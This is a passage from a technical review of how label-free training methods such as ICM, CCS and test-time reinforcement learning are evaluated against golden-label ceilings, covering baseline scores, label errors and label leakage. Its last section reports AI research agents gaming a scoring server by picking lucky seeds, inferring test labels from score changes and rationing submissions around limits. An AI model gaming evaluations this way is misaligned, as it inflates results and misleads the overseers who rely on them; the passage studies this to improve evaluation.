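The evidence from other models is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that test-time reinforcement learning matched ground-truth rewards on Qwen but often brought no gain on other model families. Zuo and colleagues, however, report gains on MATH-500 of 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 for Mistral-Nemo. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. The comparison with leaked answers used only Qwen, so for Llama and Mistral we know the improvement over the floor but not the remaining gap to the ceiling.

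### One model with three starting scores

The size of all these gains depends on the model's score before training, which varies widely between papers. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 41.6% in Shao and colleagues' experiments, 60.5% in Zuo and colleagues' and 63.6% in Zhao and colleagues'. The experiments used different prompts and different ways of sampling answers. The 22-point range is larger than the 20-point gain from test-time reinforcement learning on this model. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting score is 36.8% in one paper and 48.6% in another.

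Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence as a reward. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those published by Qwen's developers or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They attribute the low starting scores to problems such as unsuitable answer formats, faulty extraction of the final answer, wrong sampling settings and length limits. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely equal, because some of the higher scores came from few-shot prompts. But a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

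The papers contain signs of this problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. If a better prompt had brought it to 60%, the PGR would have been 0.76 instead of 0.95. The untrained 7B model scored lower on GSM8K than the 3B model, 55.3% against 67.3%. Zhao and colleagues observed that the 7B model would solve the problem and then start an unrelated one.

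In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. If poor mathematics had caused the low scores, the difference would surely have been bigger. The model's answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), against a limit of about 3,000. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of those problems. Much of that improvement probably came from finishing its answers within the limit.

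Rewarding format alone substantially improves performance for the same reason. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that early in training, rewarding a suitable format worked as well as rewarding correct answers.

### Controls that make closeness informative

A tuned prompt is the easiest control to run. The experimenter fixes the format, answer extraction, sampling settings and length limit, adds a few examples, and takes the best result as the floor. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Shao and colleagues mention that even lorem ipsum placeholder text can help this model. Tuning the prompt on labelled questions would leak labels into the floor, but that only makes the test of a label-free method stricter.

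Training on random labels or random rewards shows how much of the gain depends on the signal. Majority-vote rewards had a PGR of 0.93 with the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the floor. With the randomly rewarded model as the floor, they closed 5.7 of the 7.7 points to the ceiling, a PGR of 0.74. That second PGR is weak evidence of how majority votes compare with correct answers, because the short range and the test's 500 problems give it a standard error of about 0.3.

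The control can also support a method. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts reward messages in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, compared majority-based rewards with spurious ones on Qwen2.5-7B. The spurious rewards scored lower throughout, but still higher than the plain model. Comparing the method with spurious rewards is more useful than comparing it with the plain model, because the gain over the plain model includes improvement that any feedback would have produced.

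Testing a second model family helps show whether a result is specific to the first. Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in capability. ICM meets this standard, with results for both Llama and Claude. Its random-label control was added later and used the labels only in prompts, so nobody has yet compared models fine-tuned on ICM, golden and random labels under the same corrected prompt.

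The controls need the same model, prompt and training length as the method being tested. Random rewards took more than 100 steps to help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while other rewards helped within 50. An experimenter who stopped after 50 steps would have concluded that random rewards don't help the model.

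## Errors in golden labels and the use of human labels in their place

Golden labels are used to train the ceiling model and to score every method, including the controls with random labels. If some golden labels are wrong, the scores and the gaps between them change.

The golden labels in Wen and colleagues' experiments come from different sources. A mathematics label can be wrong because GSM8K's answer key is wrong, or because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when checking the solution, missed a bad step or rejected a valid solution that differs from GSM8K's. The TruthfulQA labels come with the benchmark, so they depend on what its creators judged to be true.

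Alpaca has no answer key. Each test label is the majority vote of four people, while each training label comes from one person. Wen and colleagues train their human-label baseline on these training labels, so the model learns from noisier labels than those used to score it.

### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong, that True and False labels are equally likely to be wrong, and that the errors are unrelated to the model's answers. A model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because a task with two possible answers has only one wrong one. So

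measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a ceiling model that is right 92% of the time scores 87.8%, and a method that is right 90% of the time scores 86.0%. The measured gap is 1.8 points instead of 2, because a label error rate of e multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e. PGR stays the same, since its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. If the floor is 60% (59% as measured), PGR is 0.94 with or without the errors.

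Errors in the golden labels make a real gap harder to detect. In an item-by-item comparison, a wrong label changes which of two disagreeing models is scored as correct, but not how often they disagree. The gap therefore shrinks while its standard error stays about the same. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the experimenter needs about 23% more items to keep the same ratio of gap to standard error.

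If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 1 − e, so a high measured score limits how large e can be. The golden-label model scored 92.0% on TruthfulQA, so at most about 8% of those test labels can be wrong at random. On mathematics, its score of 78.1% only rules out error rates above 22%. Even if 5% of the mathematics labels were wrong, correcting for this would widen the gap between ICM and golden labels from 1.1 points to 1.2.

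Alpaca could need a larger correction. If each annotator picks the better reply 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of four, with ties broken at random, is wrong 22% of the time. Measured against the majority labels, ICM scored 68.0% and the model trained on single human labels scored 65.5%. Under that assumption, their true accuracies would be about 82% and 77%, and ICM's lead would be 4.4 points instead of 2.5. If annotators were right 80% of the time, the lead would be 3.2 points.

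#### Errors on one side

The formula works only if True and False labels are equally unreliable, which may not be the case for mathematics. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rejects correct solutions but never accepts incorrect ones, all the errors are correct solutions marked False.

Label errors alone can produce a gap between two equally accurate models. Suppose half the solutions in a test set are correct, and a tenth of those are mislabelled False. A lenient model that recognises 95% of the correct solutions and 85% of the bad ones is right 90% of the time, and so is a strict model with those two rates reversed. Measured against the labels, however, the lenient model scores 85.5% and the strict one 86.5%. This one-point gap is about as large as the gaps between ICM and golden labels.

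### What audits of the labels have found

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K questions to a range of language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 flawed questions and corrected the answer to one more. In one flawed question, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas then divides his new cows among "the twenty stalls". The 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction puts the error rate at 5%. Either figure is a lower bound, because the method misses a bad question if every model agrees with the answer key.

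Models usually gave the expected answer even to a flawed question, though, so the 27 flawed questions lowered accuracy less than 27 flipped labels would have. The models averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 after the cleaning. The flawed questions therefore accounted for about five errors per model on average, or 1.6 percentage points.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. On a good item, better models match the label more often. If better models match it less often, the label is probably wrong. For each item, they estimated the probability of a match as

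c + (d − c)·S(k·(ability − difficulty))

Here S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, k is how sharply the item separates good models from bad ones, c is the probability of a match for a very weak model, and d is the same probability for a very strong one. They fitted the curve with d set to 1 and again with d set to 0, and flagged the item if 0 fit better.

This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. Land and Bikel checked the results with GPT-5.4, which classified 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others as wrong or debatable. That is about 710 flagged items and 550 unflagged ones, so the flags miss many bad labels. The flags came from disagreements between strong models, and Land and Bikel warn that a language model's verdicts are not independent of those disagreements.

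| Benchmark | Audit | Items | Suspect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 27 (9%) |
| GSM8K, multiple-choice version | Land and Bikel | 1,296 | 5 (0.4%) |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | Vendrow and colleagues | 270 | 2 (0.7%) |
| RewardBench, chat | Land and Bikel | 196 | 26 (13%) |
| RewardBench, hard chat | Land and Bikel | 412 | 41 (10%) |
| RewardBench, safety | Land and Bikel | 398 | 15 (4%) |
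| RewardBench, reasoning | Land and Bikel | 1,120 | 4 (0.4%) |

RewardBench is a set of paired chatbot replies for testing reward models. Land and Bikel's counts leave out items on which all the chat-style models gave the same answer. Those items are mostly easy and correctly labelled, so the percentages are somewhat too high for the full benchmarks. Land and Bikel also cite an audit that found enough errors in MMLU to change the ranking of models, so the results for high-school mathematics may not hold for the rest of that benchmark.

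GSM8K's final answers seem to be very reliable. The two audits found one wrong answer in 300 and five suspect items in 1,296. The worked solutions may be less reliable, because Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied reasoning errors from GSM8K. This matters for Wen and colleagues' task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each candidate solution with the steps in GSM8K's worked solution. Neither audit tested Claude's verdicts, which are probably the larger source of errors in the mathematics labels.

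### Mistakes that a model can learn

Suppose again that 5% of the test labels are wrong, but that the errors now follow a pattern, such as rejecting every solution that skips an obvious step. A model that has learned this pattern can get credit for repeating the mistake, while a model that judges those solutions correctly is marked wrong.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judges the skipped steps correctly | 92.0 | 87.8 |
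| Model that has learned the labels' mistake | 87.8 | 92.0 |

Both models judge 92% of the properly labelled solutions correctly. On the mislabelled ones, the first model is right 92% of the time, while the second matches the wrong label 92% of the time. Scored against these labels, the second model therefore appears 4.2 points better, although it is less accurate.

The golden-label model is more likely to learn mistakes in the golden labels, because its training labels come from the same source as the test labels. On mathematics, it trains on 2,560 labels that depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts. If Claude consistently rejects a certain kind of valid solution, fine-tuning can teach Llama to reject it too, and the test will count that as correct. ICM doesn't use those verdicts, so it would be marked wrong for accepting such a solution. The ceiling would then be too high and the gap too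 large. Mistakes that a label-free method shares with the golden labels have the opposite effect and make the method look better than it is.

An experimenter could look for such patterns without relabelling the whole test set. Only the items where the two models disagree affect the gap, so a careful person could relabel only those, without knowing which model gave which answer.

One reward model in Land and Bikel's audit, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, seems to have learned a benchmark's mistakes. It scores highly on RewardBench 2, and it agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as suspect on preference tasks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. If 4% of the labels are suspect, as on RewardBench, a 40-point difference on those items adds 1.6 points to the overall score. On the hard chat questions of another benchmark, RM-Bench, 32% of the items had suspect labels, so the same difference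 would add about 13 points.

The cause might be that some test items were in Skywork's 40 million training pairs, or that its developers tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel cannot tell which, because the developers have not released the training data. The other five reward models showed no general tendency to agree with wrong labels, so the problem is not typical of reward models. But a difference of a point or two between reward models could come from errors in the labels.

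#### Wrong labels in the training set

Errors in the training labels also differ in how much harm they do. Wen and colleagues checked whether wrong labels simply had little effect on their models, in which case any fairly accurate set would match golden labels. They randomly changed some labels in a correct set until it was only as accurate as ICM's, then used each set in many-shot prompts. ICM's labels consistently gave substantially better results.

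"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" suggests a possible reason why ICM's labels work better than equally accurate golden labels with random changes: they may fit the model's own understanding of what is correct. Errors in the golden labels may also explain part of the advantage. Where a golden label is wrong and ICM's is right, ICM's counts as an error but helps the model, whereas nearly all the random changes turn a right label into a wrong one. If the golden labels contain few errors, this could explain only a small part of the difference.

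### Why agreement between people is not a ceiling

When people supply the labels, researchers often treat the rate at which two annotators agree as the best score a machine can reach. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for classifiers. Their classifiers had come close to this bound in three datasets and were still below it in three others.

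If mistakes are independent, a model that is more accurate than the annotators agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. Their agreement rate is therefore not a true limit. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A perfect model agrees with either of them 80% of the time, because only the annotator makes mistakes. A classifier that levels off at the agreement rate may only be about as accurate as one annotator.

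Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items as 0 or 1, with the probability of a 1 depending on a single number. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels averaged an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. (F1 combines the share of a labeller's 1s that are right with the share of all 1s it finds.) The model scored higher because it always chose the more probable label, while the annotators answered partly at random.

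Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for what counts as a 1, made them more consistent, hid some of the information they used from the model, and added randomness to the model's answers. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model beat the agreement rate on average. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to one another. In all eight combinations where it lost, it lacked some of the annotators' information, and in seven of them it also answered partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and shared a threshold.

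Richie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are very simple, but they cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring above the agreement between annotators. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* gives an example from medicine, where three annotators assigned diagnosis codes to medical records. On the test set, one annotator's labels had F1 scores of 75.8 and 67.3 against the other two, but 79.2 against the best automatic system.

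The same annotator scored 84.6 against the golden labels, which were the majority vote of the three annotators. Annotators agree with a majority more than with each other partly because their own votes count towards it. Measuring how well a person does on such labels requires someone whose vote was not included. The paper suggests using a fourth annotator, though Alpaca's test set would need a fifth.

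When annotators all make the same mistake, agreement can be high while accuracy is low. For example, if most people prefer the longer of two replies, a majority vote will not correct that preference. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* criticises treating combined human annotations as the truth and human agreement as the best possible score.

There may be no correct label. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that treating disagreement as noise assumes a single ground truth. One person who asks for a sudoku puzzle may want the finished puzzle, and another may want to learn how to make one. The majority label then records the more popular preference, and more votes would not show which reply is better.

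### Human labels as the reference

A golden label is meant to be the correct answer, while a human label is an annotator's answer, which may be wrong. On the author-gender task, annotators matched the golden labels only 60% of the time, less often than the model did with zero-shot prompting. A method could therefore outperform the annotators on this task without eliciting anything, and still fall short of the golden-label ceiling.

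How hard it is to beat human labels depends on who gave them. The gender annotators were freelance native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, but not necessarily in guessing the gender of a blog post's author. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also used coders who had no training or trial runs and did not discuss disagreements, and it acknowledges that a trained team would probably do better than its human benchmark.

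Wen and colleagues also trained models on labels from GPT-4o, so for each task there are three sets of labels to compare:

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |

ICM beats its reference only on Alpaca, the only task whose reference is human labels. GPT-4o's labels were about as useful there as a single crowdworker's, so this reference was fairly easy to match. ICM's 2.5-point lead is also less certain than Wen and colleagues suggest when they say ICM "substantially outperforms" human labels. With 933 test pairs, the lead has a standard error of 2.2 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples.

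### Reward models and assistants trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on the data Anthropic uses to train its commercial assistants. The reference labels again come from people, but are of much higher quality than Alpaca's. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. ICM replaces the people's choices with the model's own judgments of which reply is more helpful, harmless and honest.

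#### The 2025 experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first version of the paper used nearly 400,000 comparisons from the training data of Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 of them. A preliminary reward model was trained on those 6,000 and labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set. The labels came from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Wen and colleagues call this an oversight, because they would have preferred to use the same model for the labels and the assistant.

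On RewardBench, the final reward model scored 75.0%, against 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They compared the two resulting assistants using the reward model from the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ICM-trained assistant won 60% of the comparisons.

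The released Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the human-supervised assistant in this experiment 92% of the time. If win rates combine as they do in chess ratings, it would beat the ICM-trained assistant about 88% of the time. The released model was trained for much longer and on far more data, so these win rates are little evidence about ICM, but they do show that the human-supervised assistant was a weak baseline.

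#### The revised experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet

The revised paper replaces this experiment with one on a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and also compares reward models trained on 512 and 5,000 pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. The scores for 512 human labels are calculated from ICM's reported leads of 15.2% and 6%, and are given as ranges because those leads could be either percentage points or relative differences.

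| Training labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 pairs | 63 | 74 |
| Human, 512 pairs | 54–60 | 73–75 |
| ICM, 5,000 pairs | 69 | 79 |
| Human, 5,000 pairs | slightly below 69 | above 79 |

When each set had 512 pairs, ICM's labels were better than human labels for Haiku and about as good for Sonnet. ICM's 6% lead over 512 human labels for Sonnet therefore came almost entirely from having about ten times as many pairs. Wen and colleagues argue that this advantage is fair where human labels are expensive, since unlabelled pairs are practically unlimited.

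Errors in the test labels cannot explain why most of these reward models scored close to chance on the hard chat questions. If 10% of the hard chat labels are wrong, as Land and Bikel's audit suggests, a perfect reward model would still score about 90%.

Wen and colleagues then trained two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants, one with the ICM reward model and one with the human-supervised reward model, and scored their replies with a Claude 4 Opus reward model. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM-trained one scored higher on chat and safety, and the other scored higher on mathematics and coding.

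This result is weaker for ICM than the 60% win rate in the first version, but the model, the data and the judge all changed, so it is hard to say why. The average also depends on the mix of requests, and the human-supervised assistant would have scored higher overall if the test had included more mathematics and coding.

#### What the judge cannot detect

A judge that made only random errors would be a minor problem, because it would understate the difference between the assistants but still favour the better one. If it picked the worse reply 20% of the time, a true win rate of 67% would come out as 60%, by the same formula as for test labels.

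However, a reward model built on human supervision learns which replies people prefer, including replies whose faults they failed to notice. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 requests. On 80 of them, the judge can recognise the better reply, and each assistant wins 40. The other 20 ask for complicated programs. One assistant writes polished programs with a hidden fault, and the other writes plainer ones that work. If the judge prefers the polished programs every time, the assistant with the faulty code wins 60 to 40, when it should have lost 40 to 60.

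This kind of error could favour either assistant. The human-supervised assistant was trained on preferences like those the judge was trained on, so it may have learned the same preferences. The ICM-trained assistant learned from a model trained on a great deal of human writing, and it may also have learned to prefer answers that only look right. Shrivastava and colleagues raise a similar concern, that simple label-free methods may fail where people's beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong.

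Claude 4 Opus may notice some faults that human raters miss, because it is more capable than the assistants it scores. But its training as a reward model doesn't teach it to penalise faults that people never marked down, so the assistants could tie and still differ in these faults. Those are the errors that unsupervised elicitation is meant to avoid. For code, running the programs against tests would reveal some of them without relying on anyone's preferences.

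## How labels enter experiments on methods that should not use them

Golden labels can distort the comparison with the ceiling even when they are all correct. An experimenter may use them to choose a setting or decide when to stop training. The supposedly label-free method then benefits from information that would be unavailable on a task without labels. This raises the method's score but not the ceiling, so the measured gap is too small.

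### Choosing a probe by its test accuracy

Burns and colleagues (2022) used test accuracy to decide which side of each Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probe means "Yes". This makes little difference for a good probe. If a probe is right on 71% of questions, as CCS was on average, 15 labelled questions would be enough to pick the correct side 96% of the time.

Using labels to choose the probe's direction makes more difference when the probe has found something other than truth. Suppose it tracks the length of the answer, which matches the correct label on 40% of the items in one dataset and 60% in another. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, if the direction is fixed, but 60% if labels are used to choose the better direction for each dataset. CCS averaged 61.7% on GPT-J, one of the weaker models in the experiment, so a score like that is only modest evidence that the probe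 found truth. Choosing a direction doesn't raise the score of zero-shot prompting, the floor, because its answers are already "Yes" or "No".

The same paper describes a way to find the direction without labels, though only in principle. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups, one must be true and the other false. The combined statement "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must then be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the "false" group. This works only if the model can also judge combined statements.

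Another choice is which layer supplies the activations. Burns and colleagues (2022) used the last layer for their main results, although middle layers worked better for two of their models. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest CCS loss, which requires no labels. In a side experiment on how few examples CCS needs, however, they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can't be identified without labels.

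When Wen and colleagues compared Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) with CCS, they used test accuracy to choose the best layer and the better direction for CCS. CCS still lost by 10 points on mathematics, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca. Because the test labels helped CCS, these gaps may understate ICM's lead. But the same CCS scores would overstate how close CCS comes to the golden-label ceiling.

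On Alpaca, the best CCS probe scored 53.0%, which may be due entirely to picking the best result. If someone trained a useless probe on each of Llama 70B's 80 layers, tested them all on the 933 Alpaca pairs and scored each in its better direction, the best would score about 54%. That figure assumes the results for different layers are unrelated, but neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which would lower it somewhat.

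### Knowing when to stop

Training on imperfect labels often helps at first and hurts later. Experimenters usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They need golden labels to tell which checkpoint is the most accurate, and otherwise have to guess.

ICM has the same problem while it is still building its set of labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce it on Alpaca, label accuracy fell from about 75% to about 46%, and stopping at the peak would have hidden this. They thought reporting the peak would be unfair because a user without labels could not find it, especially when accuracy stays high so briefly.

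ICM's own score is not an obvious substitute, because it tends to fall as the set grows, even when nothing has gone wrong. Dividing the score by the number of labels would correct for this, but the average could still be high for wrong labels, since they can be as predictable as right ones. It would be useful to know whether the average fell when accuracy collapsed on Alpaca.

Burns and colleagues (2023) measured how much weak-to-strong training gains from knowing when to stop. Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes well before finishing one pass through the training data.

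On language tasks, stopping training at the best point according to golden labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. It was 10 points better than the rule used in the main experiments, which was to stop when the student agreed best with the weak supervisor's labels on held-out examples. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points, which is large for a task on which students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Adding an extra round of training on the text of the replies brought the PGR to 30–40%, about the same as on the other tasks.

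Burns and colleagues (2023) call it cheating to use golden labels to decide when to stop training, and do not count it as a valid method. They use it to show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning the supervisor's mistakes. When students were far stronger than their supervisors, stopping on golden labels instead of weak ones added 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. The confidence method therefore depends less on choosing when to stop, which nobody can do well without labels. Its PGR alone would not show this advantage.

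Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy partly selects for luck. If chance makes accuracy vary between equally good checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above their average, which is enough to hide a gap like the 1.1 points between ICM and golden labels on mathematics. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned for a fixed three passes through the data, which leaves less room for this kind of luck.

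### What balanced classes give away

Most datasets in these experiments have about as many True labels as False ones, usually because the experimenters used the labels to balance them. A method that relies on this balance is therefore using information about the answers.

Knowing that exactly half of the solutions are correct can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model labels 100 solutions, 50 of them correct, and marks 48 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones True. Its accuracy is 58%. Now suppose it labels True only the 50 solutions it rates most likely to be correct. If 42 of those are correct, it mislabels only eight wrong solutions and eight correct ones, so its accuracy rises to 84%, although its ranking of the solutions has not changed. If only 10 of the 100 solutions had been correct, however, the same rule would have labelled at least 40 wrong ones True.

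The rebalanced zero-shot baseline in the CCS experiments moves the threshold for "Yes" until half of the answers are on each side. Using the class balance in this way raised the baseline's score by more than four points, which made CCS's lead over it smaller.

Burns and colleagues (2023) balanced their language datasets by dropping items from the larger class whenever it made up more than 55% of the data. Their confidence method sets its threshold so that exactly half of each training batch falls on each side. They acknowledge that this builds an assumption about the labels into training. Setting the threshold this way had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and datasets, but it significantly improved results in a few cases. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of each class from the weak supervisor's predictions, which would not require golden labels. Under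 the stricter rules that Canavan and colleagues set for unsupervised elicitation, a method may not rely on knowing the share of correct answers.

### Answers that share a label in TruthfulQA

ICM's consistency rule doesn't require labels on mathematics, because anyone can see that two final answers differ without knowing which is correct. TruthfulQA is more complicated, because several of the answers listed for a question can be true and several false.

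For both TruthfulQA and mathematics, Wen and colleagues describe the rule as a ban on two different answers both being True. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the TruthfulQA experiments enforced a stronger rule, in which two answers to a question must have the same label if their golden labels match and different labels if they differ. This rule reveals which answers have the same golden label, though not which answers are true.

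Their example is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" All the listed answers have the same golden label. To see what the rule can do here, take four invented answers: Paris, Hamburg, Barcelona and Milan. All four are false, because Paris is a capital and the other three are smaller than Istanbul and Saint Petersburg. Suppose the model gives Paris a 2% chance of being True and each of the other three a 60% chance.

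| Rule | Paris | Hamburg | Barcelona | Milan | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | False | True | True | True | 1 of 4 |
| At most one answer is True | False | True | False | False | 3 of 4 |
| All four have the same label | False | False | False | False | 4 of 4 |

With the rule in the bottom row, the model has to label all four answers True or all four False. If it treats the answers as independent, all True has a probability of 0.02 × 0.6³, or about 0.004, and all False has 0.98 × 0.4³, or about 0.063, which makes all False about 15 times more likely. The model's knowledge about Paris therefore corrects the labels of the three cities it was wrong about. The ordinary rule in the middle row also helps, but it leaves one mistake because it cannot show that every answer on the list is false.

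Shrivastava and colleagues point out that ICM could get these labels right even if no single answer were obviously wrong. Four different cities cannot all be the biggest, so if a prompt labeled all four claims True, the model would probably predict those labels less confidently. That would lower ICM's score for them and make ICM more likely to choose the all-False set.

The experiments do not measure how much this leak helped, but it cannot account for most of ICM's 31-point improvement over zero-shot prompting, because removing the consistency rule, and with it the leak, only moderately lowered ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA. It is less certain that ICM would match the golden-label ceiling without the leak, since even a small contribution from it could be larger than the 1.1 points that separated ICM from golden labels.

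Wen and colleagues reran ICM on a copy of the data without labels, but this might not have caught such a leak. The copy may still have included each item's identifier, which in these datasets shows which combinations of labels are possible.

### An automated search with unlimited scoring

Labels also influence a method when researchers score an idea against them and use the result to decide what to try next. Burns and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they checked their results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. Software that does research can repeat this cycle far more often than people can.

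Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The copies worked as agents, writing code and running experiments on their own. They were asked to find ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels that would give the highest possible PGR. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The researchers chose small models so that a training run would take less than two hours. They built three tasks, each with an ordinary test set and another that differed from the training data.

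| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Other test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judging solutions in mathematics | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Judging programs | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared code and findings with the others, and started with a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

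The agents had no direct access to the golden labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. Because the PGR depends on the labels, every reply contained a little information about them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning that the agents used it to choose between methods, not only to measure the final one.

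Some agents exploited the scores by training many copies of a model with different random seeds, keeping the copy with the highest PGR and using it to train the next generation. Others worked out a few of the test labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions prevented these exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same exploits.

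Other shortcuts bypassed the weak teacher. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. For programs, agents could group solutions by the model that seemed to have written them and check which groups were right more often, or they could run the code. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing the labels at every level of difficulty, but none of them had predicted what the agents found. The shortcuts also worked on the second test set, so testing on it did not expose them.

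Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They also ran the main search only on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find. But the 0.97 was measured on test data that had guided the search, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Luck with random seeds alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. As a rough example, if the floor and ceiling were 20 points apart and a thousand equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 3.2 points above the average. That would add 0.16 to the PGR. Using each winner to train the next model could add more, but the agents gained 0.74.

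Some of their methods also have sensible ways to make choices without golden labels. One, which builds on CCS and has a PGR of 0.93, uses the layer with the lowest training loss and the direction that agrees more often with the weak teacher. It also averages 16 models trained with different seeds. If the ceiling was a single model, this averaging gave the method an advantage unrelated to labels.

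#### Results on other tasks

A better test is whether a method works on tasks that played no part in its development. The researchers took two of the methods the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot judgements, which were much weaker for coding.

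The result on mathematics is good evidence that the best method does more than fit the chat test set, but the test is not quite clean. Although the researchers did not change the methods, they allowed themselves to tune the settings for each new task. If they used the PGR to tune them, some information from the labels entered here as well.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post calls it one of the top methods and gives its PGR on the chat task as 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on Claude.

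The method uses the strong model's judgments to correct the weak teacher's labels. It asks the strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of item. It combines the strong model's answers with these reliability estimates to compute a new probability for each label, then trains the student on these probabilities. Then it repeats the process with the student's predictions.

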